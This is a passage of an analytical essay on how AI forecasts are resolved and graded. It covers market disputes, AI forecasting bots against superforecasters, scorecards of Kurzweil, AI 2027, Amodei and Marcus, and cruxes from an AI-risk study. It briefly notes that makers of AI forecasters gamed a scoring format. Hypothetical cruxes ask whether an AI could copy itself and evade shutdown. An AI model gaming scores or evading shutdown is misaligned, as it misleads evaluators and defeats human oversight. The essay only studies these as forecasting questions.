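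Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, ran into a problem with resolution criteria when he offered to bet 10,000 dollars that a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI would not resolve by the end of 2028. In January 2026 a commenter objected that a system that clearly wasn't general could meet all the criteria for weakly general AI. If Metaculus resolved that question because of such a system, people who expected AGI soon would get credit they hadn't earned. If the criteria proved too ambiguous to apply, the question might never resolve, which would favour people who expected AGI late.

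Grilo answered that his bet used the much stricter definition of superintelligence, which requires AI to match the best humans at any task. The commenter replied that the question is about how long superintelligence will take to arrive after weakly general AI. If people can't agree on the first date, they can't calculate the interval, even if the second date is obvious. Under Grilo's terms, no money would change hands in that case. An unclear definition can cause this problem for every question and bet that refers to it.

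Metaculus can cancel a question that it can't resolve fairly. In its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, it cancelled 30 of 327 questions, or about 9%. Forecasters lose only the time they spent on a cancelled question, but when money is at stake, any decision by the judges leaves someone worse off.

In June 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit by the end of the month. He went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. The market resolved as "no" after traders disputed the result. People who hold a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on such disputes, and their votes count in proportion to their holdings. Voters who side with the minority lose part of what they hold, so each has a reason to vote for the answer they expect others to choose. They can also have money on the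 market they are judging. Gwern judged a bet about five AI pictures with no money on the result and no such reason to match other people's answers.

People with millions of dollars at stake have failed to agree on what counts as a suit, and a contract on "AGI" is likely to cause worse disputes. Some Manifold users avoid such disputes by letting one person's opinion settle a market. *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* could resolve to its author's "subjective credence", the author's own probability that an existing AI system could out-forecast the community, so traders were partly forecasting the author's judgment. The author promised not to bet.

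AI could reduce the work of resolving questions, though mainly those that people already find easy to resolve. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested combinations of language models as judges. The best combination was right on about 93% of sports questions, but every system did badly in the more ambiguous categories.

### Thin markets, prizes and insiders

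Long-dated markets attract few traders because traders could earn more by putting their money elsewhere. A contract on AGI by the end of 2035 can therefore stay at 10 cents even if many traders are sure the right price is 5. This may be one reason Le found that prices on distant events were too close to 50%, though the study can't separate it from other causes, such as a liking for long shots. Interest on positions helps, but a professional trader can still make money faster on bets that settle the same day, such as those on sports games.

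Metaculus has no such problem, but its prizes can encourage exaggeration. Suppose a contest has five unrelated yes-or-no questions and a single prize for the best Brier score. Quinn honestly gives each event an 80% chance. If 32 rivals each claim certainty about a different combination of outcomes, one of them will get a perfect score, so Quinn can't win.

Metaculus reduces this incentive by dividing its prize money among many users in proportion to the square of their total scores, but squaring the scores still rewards some risk-taking. Someone choosing between a certain 100 points and a coin flip for 180 or nothing would expect more money from the coin flip, even though it averages only 90 points. In 2018 Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a remedy in which the organizer holds a lottery on each question, with a better score earning a better chance of winning, and gives the prize to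 whoever wins the most lotteries.

Some competitors also look for flaws in the scoring. On a few questions where the answer had to be a whole number, makers of AI forecasters put all their probability on whole numbers. This raised their scores without making their forecasts better, and people drawing a curve on the website couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus changed the format of those questions when it noticed.

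Real-money markets tempt AI company employees to trade on inside information, because many contracts depend on when a company will release a product or whose model will top a ranking. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information to trade on prediction markets. It also quoted an analysis by Unusual Whales, a trading-data tracker, which found that 13 accounts with no trading history had together bet about $300,000 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025. This doesn't prove that the traders were insiders, but it is hard to explain as luck.

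Insiders make a market's price more accurate shortly before an announcement, which helps people who follow the price without betting. But other traders lose money to them, and may leave once they suspect they are betting against employees. A market that loses these traders will be less informative about questions no one has inside information about, such as the effect of AI on wages in 2035.

### AI systems as forecasters

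AI systems now compete on the same kinds of questions as people. In 2026, the results of the two main comparisons seemed to conflict. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. In September, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reported that professional forecasters had outperformed AI systems in Metaculus's spring tournament.

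| | ForecastBench | Metaculus, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human side | Median of 39 superforecasters | Combined forecast of 10 professionals |
| When people forecast | Once, in July 2024 | During the tournament |
| AI side | One system at a time | Combined forecast of the 10 best bots |
| Questions | Different ones for people and new AI systems | The same 99 for both |
| Help from other forecasters | Entrants see a market price | Bots can't see the professionals' forecasts |

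The two results differ less than they seem to. The professionals led by 1.25 points a question, meaning the bots gave the actual outcomes about 1% less probability on average. If the two teams were equally good, the professionals would lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points, or about 18% less probability from the bots, and luck could not plausibly explain that gap.

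The newest results, from December 2026, are closer still. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points for the professionals. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

ForecastBench compares people and AI systems that answered different questions. For questions taken from prediction markets and platforms, it adjusts for this by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 (a Brier score of 0.083 against 0.100 on 57 such questions), while the top AI system, from the company Cassi, beat it by 0.022 on a different set. Both margins are uncertain enough that either the superforecasters or the AI system could really be ahead.

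Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone in 2024 and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells their forecasts, but its own project's experiments support the point about teams. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single AI system with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. Both objections are fair, and nobody has measured which matters more. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

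A bigger difficulty is that ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The benchmark's own basic models did little better than answering 50% to everything when they weren't given the price, and when they were, they still did worse than if they had copied it. Some of the AI accuracy on these questions therefore comes from the people who set the prices.

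AI systems that trade have to beat the market price to profit. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave leading models real money in early 2026, and they lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. Specialized systems may do much better. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander recalls meeting a company founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such accounts may be unrepresentative, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it at a conference.

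People seem to have underestimated this kind of AI progress too. In a panel survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030 (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). Five months later, the institute announced that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. In August, de Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

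By November, Alexander (2026) thought, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI matched or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers should find out how far this success extends to other kinds of questions. The spring tournament's questions resolved within about five months. A high score on them is no better evidence that an AI system can predict when AGI will arrive than that a person can.

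### Better forecasts and better forecasters

Experiments and long-running records both show that combining forecasts makes them more accurate, but adding more forecasters does not always help. Prieto found that forecasts on AI questions were no more accurate with around 100 forecasters than with 25. In the summer 2026 tournament, the ten best bots together nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points. Much of the benefit comes from choosing and weighting the forecasters well.

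There is much less evidence that using a platform improves a person's own calibration. Average scores can improve just because people with poor scores leave. The Good Judgment Project's experiments did improve individual forecasters, but through lessons and organized teams, which someone who joins Polymarket doesn't get. A market can also be well calibrated while many of its traders are overconfident and lose money to the rest.

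Few public figures take part in forecasting platforms, so the platforms put little pressure on them. A commentator with a large audience has little to gain from a public score and could be embarrassed by it. Kiko Llaneras, a Spanish data journalist, was an exception, and agreed in autumn 2026 to compete against Metaculus users. Metaculus (2026) offered to add $2,500 to a $5,000 prize pool if the Community Prediction beat him. Platforms can also ask their users about claims by people who don't take part, as Metaculus did with the bet between Marcus and Brundage. But if the original claim was vague, the person who made it can reply that the question isn't what they meant.

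## Scoring what public figures have said about AI

People who never bet, state a probability or join a forecasting platform often have years of essays, interviews and posts on record. Anyone can grade these statements without the speaker's permission, so this method covers chief executives and columnists whom the other methods miss. But the grader has to decide afterwards which statements count as predictions, what they meant, how confident the speaker was and what would make them true, all of which bettors and panels settle in advance.

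### From a book to a score

Volunteers have graded few people's predictions as thoroughly as Ray Kurzweil's. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, and he counted 127 of his 147 predictions for that year (86%) as correct. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) split the book's predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false.

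Armstrong used every prediction, which avoided picking only the best or the worst, but the score still depended on how he split them into separate statements. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though most local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two for a passage whose main claim was wrong. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score, because if three statements depend on a fourth, one mistake counts as four.

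The volunteers then had to decide what Kurzweil meant. One commenter suspected that he called a technology "common" once anyone could buy it, while most readers would take the word to mean that they would see it often. Friendly graders will score a vague prediction higher than hostile graders will.

Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so nobody could measure his calibration. A grader can supply the missing numbers, but different graders would choose different numbers for the same word. Suppose Rosa takes "likely" to mean 60% and Sam takes it to mean 90%. If the event doesn't happen, Rosa gives the speaker a Brier score of 0.36 and Sam gives 0.81. Most graders avoid this problem by counting hits and misses, which scores a guess the same way as a prediction made with certainty.

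Armstrong's nine volunteers rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true. A separate group, recruited through a volunteering website, rated only 30% that way. According to a second *Assessing Kurzweil* post, 18 people had volunteered for the first group, but half never took part. Graders also make factual mistakes, such as marking a correct prediction false because they haven't heard of an existing product.

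In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. They rated 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. They disagreed most about whether computers had become so widespread that not having one was rarely a problem for a student.

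The programmer Dan Luu (2022) graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and found only 7% of them accurate. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited the same list and repeated the 86% figure. That figure counts 12 predictions that were a year or two off as correct, but without them it would still be 78%, so leniency about dates explains little of the gap.

### AI 2027 and its own graders

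In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

For each numerical prediction, the group estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario, expressed as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. For example, in the scenario the leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took six months to reach that valuation, which by this simple measure is a third of the predicted pace.

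| Prediction | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends heavily on how it averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%, because it thought computing power was a weaker indicator than other measures of how capable AI had become.

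An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the seven computing predictions average 1.0, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, average 0.55. The mean of all fifteen predictions is then 0.76, while the mean of the five category averages is 0.64.

The group gave a sensible reason for using categories, but only after seeing the results. AI would take over programming around the middle of 2027 at 84% of the scenario's pace, and seven or eight months later at 65%.

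The group also had to choose which version of a forecast to grade, because its published graph of the length of software tasks AI would be able to complete contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in the group's corrected curve but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published one. Readers in 2025 saw the published curve, so it is the fairer test of what the group told the public, though the corrected curve is a better test of the group's model.

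People who grade themselves are not always lenient. The AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, partly because the group had started from too high an estimate for early 2025. In the comments, the group wrote that the resulting grade was "arguably" too harsh, but let it stand. An outside review in autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had put progress only about a month behind the scenario. Five months of progress in the six since publication would be 83% of the predicted pace.

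The grades for the scenario's descriptions of events are less convincing. The group judged most of these descriptions to be on schedule, including several about a fictional AI called Agent-1. One reader pointed out that, on the group's own graph, Agent-1 could complete tasks that take a person between a week and a month, but no real model came close. Another asked which company was supposed to have the head start of up to two months, since different companies led in different areas.

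Later in 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may reflect faster progress, but the group had also changed what it graded. It had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions, and it now graded AI's effect on research inside companies separately from the effect of public models. Its biggest miss was on a survey measure of how much attention the public pays to AI, which showed no increase. The group wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. It may be right, but people rarely look for a better measure when their prediction was correct. Comparing the February figure with the later one would require grading the same predictions by the same rules on both dates.

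### A grade that depends on the reading

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". A scorecard published two years later graded eight of his claims: three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

Aschenbrenner's prediction that was graded wrong was that freely downloadable models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret methods. By mid-2026 the best downloadable models were only about three to six months behind the best private ones. On a narrow reading he was right, because the best models remained private. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depended on it. Locking up the best model delays rivals only briefly if they can download a nearly equal one within months.

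This is a good reason, and the grader also wrote that the verdict would change if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. A reader replied that investors were paying enormous sums for the private companies, so those companies must have a lasting advantage. The grader answered that a company can profit from being first even if others later gain the same abilities.

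The score also depended on which claims were chosen. The grader discussed Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI revenue, which was well behind schedule, but left it out of the eight claims. Including it as a miss would have raised the number of wrong claims from one to two, with three still on track. "On track" is also a weaker verdict than "correct", since a claim about 2027 can be on track in 2026 and still fail.

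### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought the world was three to six months away from a point where "AI is writing 90% of the code". In 12 months, he added, AI might be "writing essentially all of the code". Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) records his words.

The 90% forecast was therefore due by 10 September 2025, and the other by March 2026. He was also more confident about the first, since he said "I think we will be there" about 90% and only "may" about nearly all. If a grader reads "I think we will be there" as a 70% probability, a miss gets a Brier score of 0.49. If the grader reads it as a 90% probability, a miss gets 0.81.

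Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to measure it.

| Possible reading | Evidence | Likely verdict for September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of new code everywhere | About 25% at Google in late 2024, roughly 30% at Microsoft by mid-2025 | Wrong |
| 90% of lines at Anthropic | Amodei later claimed this, then qualified it | Disputed |
| 90% of the work of programming | Engineers still planned, directed and checked it | Wrong |

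The figures for Google and Microsoft come from AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months*. The companies announced them before the deadline and may not have counted in the same way, but the figures are so far below 90% that neither problem matters much.

Most people who heard the forecast would have understood it to mean code in general. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported it that week as 90% of "all the code produced". Amodei later defended the forecast by pointing to Anthropic and some companies it works with. Critics noted that he qualified even this narrower claim when Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff pressed him.

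Graders agreed more on the verdict than on the reasons for it. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, which answered "Grade: F". *Exactly Six Months Ago* gives the verdict "Not even close", but it misstates the forecast by saying Amodei expected AI to write nearly all code within three months. In a forum discussion titled *Dario Amodei*, one contributor called the forecast "False in the relevant sense" and refused to count lines of code, because a simple script can produce any number of them. Another replied that lines are a natural measure of how much code there is. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball gave a milder verdict, saying Amodei was wrong mainly because he had put it too simply.

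By then the evidence from AI companies had changed. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as saying that Claude had written all 49 of the code changes he shipped in two days. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher called Roon no longer wrote any code either. Two enthusiasts at companies that sell the tools can't establish a figure for the industry, but their accounts do suggest that Amodei was wrong by months rather than decades about how the leading companies would work.

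Amodei has since distinguished several stages. According to *The AI Coding Prediction Everyone Got Wrong*, a summary of his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, having AI write 90% of the code raises productivity, but most of the need for engineers would disappear only much later. The distinction is useful, but he drew it after the deadline, and the forecast he made was wrong. A multiplier like the AI Futures Project's would also show how close the forecast came at the companies he knew best, which a score of "wrong" leaves out.

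### Grading the sceptics

Gary Marcus judged that all seven of his predictions for 2024 had come true. A critic he asked to review them gave him 3.25 out of seven. They agreed that companies had cut prices to compete and that nobody had stopped language models from making things up. They disagreed most about Marcus's prediction of no massive advance, to which he had added "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5".

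OpenAI did not release GPT-5 in 2024, so Marcus was right on a narrow reading. He also deserved credit for boldness, because a prediction market in January 2024 gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would come out that year. The critic read the prediction broadly and marked it false, because the first models trained to reason at length before answering came out in 2024. Giving Marcus the point would have raised his score to 4.25. Marcus called the review "incredibly uncharitable".

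Reading their claims narrowly would have helped Marcus on GPT-5, Aschenbrenner on downloadable models and perhaps Amodei on code. A grader who reads allies' claims narrowly and opponents' claims broadly can produce almost any ranking. One safeguard is to have someone remove the speaker's name and decide what the claim means before anyone checks the outcome.

A much larger review, Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, is more favorable to Marcus. Goldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and score them against the evidence up to 2 March 2026. Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms, such as those about security flaws.

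The review isn't sound enough to measure his accuracy. No person checked the verdicts. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, Goldblatt conceded that it is circular to have language models score claims about language models. ChatGPT compared the claims with documents from AI companies, which have little reason to publish their own failures. Claude relied on its own judgment without a published list of evidence.

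Repeated claims can also skew a score. ChatGPT sorted the claims into 164 themes, averaging more than 13 claims each. Suppose a columnist writes 90 times that chatbots make mistakes, which is true, and ten times that the industry will collapse within a year, which is false. The columnist scores 90% if every statement counts, but 50% if each distinct claim counts once.

Luu graded another sceptic by hand in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. He chose Zitron, a writer, as the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. Luu found Zitron wrong on the predictions that Luu could check, and on the reasoning behind them. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron had set no date for Meta's decline, so a defender could say it hasn't happened yet, but he had also claimed that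 the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow, and Meta's growth counts against that claim.

Luu disclosed his own investments and opinions and applied similar standards to Kurzweil. He concluded that Kurzweil and Zitron make the same mistake in opposite directions, with Kurzweil repeatedly predicting unlimited progress and Zitron repeatedly predicting none. Zitron's record is no evidence about Marcus's, and judging sceptics in general would require a sample that was not selected for outspokenness.

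### Language models as graders

Language models could make such samples practical, and they already grade clear questions well. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that wrote and resolved 1,499 questions. An expert forecaster checked 100 of them and found four errors. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

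Two of the four errors were wrong answers. In the other two, the system answered questions it should have cancelled, out of only three that needed cancelling. Three questions are far too few to measure this weakness, but it could matter a lot for public statements, many of which are too vague to grade. Armstrong's volunteers could not decide on slightly more than 10% of Kurzweil's statements. If a model also missed two-thirds of these, about 7% of all its verdicts would be on statements that nobody can fairly call right or wrong.

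*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a test by Chainlink Labs in which GPT-4o resolved 1,660 Polymarket markets. It answered 99.7% of the sports questions correctly. It struggled to work out which of two announcements came first, or how often Donald Trump said "steel mill" at a rally, which required transcribing a video. Grading a public figure's predictions often requires the same kind of work, because what the person predicted depends on the exact words and their date.

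Both tests started from written questions. Goldblatt's review has no human-checked error rate for the separate task of finding predictions in years of essays and deciding which remarks were jokes or exaggeration. Using two models helps less if they make the same mistakes. If each is wrong 5% of the time, both will be wrong on one claim in 400 when their errors are independent, but on one in 20 when they always make the same errors.

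### One hit in five

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI and has two language models check the verdicts. By 4 September 2026 it had logged 11 predictions and settled five, only one of which was a hit.

The four misses were Amodei's forecast about code, Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, which shows Hinton was wrong to say people should stop training for the job. But that growth doesn't directly test whether AI reads scans better than radiologists do.

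The hit, credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, was for an AI winning a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. He had given this a probability of at least 16% and thought it would probably not happen. He gets the same credit as someone who had been certain, and would presumably have been given a miss if no AI had won.

Predictions that attract attention are usually bold, so a 20% hit rate doesn't necessarily mean poor forecasting. A careful forecaster who gave each of the five a 20% chance would have expected one hit. Even if the five were a random sample of all public predictions about AI, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate would run from about 1% to 72%. Adding two correct forecasts, *AI 2027*'s on revenue and Marcus's on price cuts, would raise the observed rate from 20% to 43%.

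A high hit rate can also mislead, because the predictions may have been easy. Luu gave Bryan Caplan a score of 100% but noted that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and takes the other side of other people's bad bets. State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. That record is impressive if informed readers would have given each prediction a 30% chance, but poor if they would have given each one 70%.

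A grader can supply the missing baseline by looking up what other people expected at the time. For one of Marcus's claims, the grader can use the prediction market on GPT-5. This is harder for older statements. One reader of Kurzweil's 1999 book remembered marking in the margins, while still at school, which predictions seemed right. Those notes would be a better baseline than a guess made today about what was obvious then.

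None of this helps much with predictions about AGI, which have no outcome yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a study of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, which found that experts' forecasts closely resembled both non-experts' forecasts and earlier forecasts that had failed. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, instead analysed five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's book and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. Graders can judge the argument behind a prediction without waiting for the result, but their judgment depends even more on their own opinions.

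### Whether grading changes forecasters

The clearest example of a forecaster acting on a grade is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In 2026 he moved his forecast for fully automated programming one month earlier because of how the predictions in *AI 2027* compared with events. The change was small, and he was grading his own work. Grading probably didn't cause the larger changes that he and his colleague Eli Lifland made in both directions during 2025 and 2026, because many other forecasters changed their forecasts in the same directions.

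People graded by others seem to change less. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years, medical progress would add more than a year to people's remaining lifespan every year. By 2016 he had moved the deadline to 2029. Luu found that Kurzweil kept using the same method for new predictions after the old ones failed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass famine. When asked about it in 2015, he said his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". This fits the experiments on accountability, in which people who had already committed to a position mostly defended it.

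One commenter on Goldblatt's review thought that Marcus had become more accurate each year, and another suspected that he now criticizes AI mainly where most experts agree. If both are right, his accuracy could have risen without his judgment improving. His recent predictions have also had less time to fail. Nobody has tested the effect of public grading in a randomized experiment.

Amodei has kept making bold forecasts with short deadlines. In January 2026, four months after his 90% forecast failed, he told the World Economic Forum that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That deadline is January 2027. Graders still have a few weeks to write down which companies count and how much human checking is allowed, and to ask Amodei whether he accepts their interpretation.

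## Bringing two opposed camps to shared questions

People who grade old statements have to guess what the speaker would have accepted as a fair test. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree choose the tests together beforehand. They look for possible events in the next few years, often called cruxes, whose outcome would change their minds about a larger claim. Each person then estimates how likely each event is, and how likely the larger claim would be if it happened and if it didn't.

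Christiano and Yudkowsky found in 2021 that negotiating a bet involves much of the same work as finding a crux. A crux needs no stake, however, and the two people don't have to disagree about how likely it is. If both consider an event 30% likely, they can't bet against each other on it, but they can still use it as a crux if seeing it happen would change what either of them thinks about the larger claim.

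### What a question is worth

Suppose Tara thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100, and Uri thinks the chance is 1%. They consider asking whether testers will find, by 2030, an AI that can copy itself and resist shutdown.

| | Tara | Uri | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe today | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 40% | 10% | |
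| Chance of catastrophe after a "yes" | 35% | 5.5% | 29.5 points |
| Chance of catastrophe after a "no" | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

Each person's probabilities have to be consistent. Tara's 20% has to equal 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10%, because if she expected to be more worried on average after hearing the answer, she should already be more worried now.

To find the gap each of them expects, multiply the two possible gaps by that person's own chances of a "yes" and a "no":

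Tara: 0.4 × 29.5 + 0.6 × 9.5 = 17.5 points
Uri: 0.1 × 29.5 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 11.5 points.

Tara expects the answer to close the gap by 1.5 points, and Uri expects it to close the gap by 7.5. Neither expects their own probability to change on average, so each expects the narrowing to come from a change in the other's probability.

A question can also be valuable to one person regardless of the gap. The usual measure is how much the answer should improve that person's log score on the larger claim. If Tara had to forecast the catastrophe today, she would expect a log score of

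−0.2 ln(0.2) − 0.8 ln(0.8) = 0.500.

The same calculation gives 0.647 after a "yes" and 0.325 after a "no", or 0.454 on average. The answer is therefore worth 0.046 to her, about 9% of what she would gain by knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The figure for Uri is 11%, so the question is about as informative to him as to her, even though his probability would move by only a few points.

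### Paying people to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that four months of paid argument in the 2022 tournament on existential risk changed few minds, even among the most active participants. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

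Several participants offered explanations in the comments. One said he had often changed his mind in conversation, but perhaps never in a comment thread, which was how the teams argued. Another recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject by the time they came. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the best advocates for many arguments may have left.

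### The 2024 study of AI risk

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much closer contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

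Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Even that small movement had little to do with persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well either, because in a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side had used. But people can summarize an argument without appreciating how strong it is, and some participants still thought that the other group had missed their point.

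The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on 37 of them. The best shared question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, and reported the numbers for the median pair.

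| | Concerned participant | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe today | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Chance of catastrophe after a "yes" | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe after a "no" | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

The study combines the two chances of a "yes" into one, 22%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. At 22%, the expected gap shrinks by about one point, or 4.6%. The reduction is 5.35% on the study's own measure, which uses log scores. This was the best shared question the 22 participants found, after about 1,200 hours of combined work if the medians were typical.

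The sceptic in this pair should expect the gap to shrink by 1.8 points, because a "no" is likely and would reassure the other person. The concerned participant should expect almost no change, because even a "yes" would barely move the sceptic. The gap would narrow mainly if several years passed without bad news. The question's wording also leaves room for dispute. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether an AI counts as evading shutdown if spare copies start up in its place, or only if it can break into other people's secure computers.

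Some favourite subjects for bets were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their forecast if US economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if AI wrote popular apps and published review articles on its own. The groups' median probabilities that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 were 43% and 2%, so they could easily have bet on it. But ten of the 22 people thought such growth would signal more danger, eight thought it would signal less, and four thought it would make no difference. After a bet on explosive growth, like the one MacAskill joined in 2026, these people would still argue about what the result meant.

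For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Participants probably weren't simply deferring to thinkers they trust, because they may reasonably assume that whatever persuaded those thinkers would also persuade them. But the results suggest that neither side trusts the other's judgment much.

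### Did anyone change as they said they would?

One of the study's questions was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving any of a list of famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The answer is apparently yes. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof should count, since Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* credited it to the company's internal model. A panel decides whether AI supplied the key pieces of the solution, and it is hard to see why it would reject this proof.

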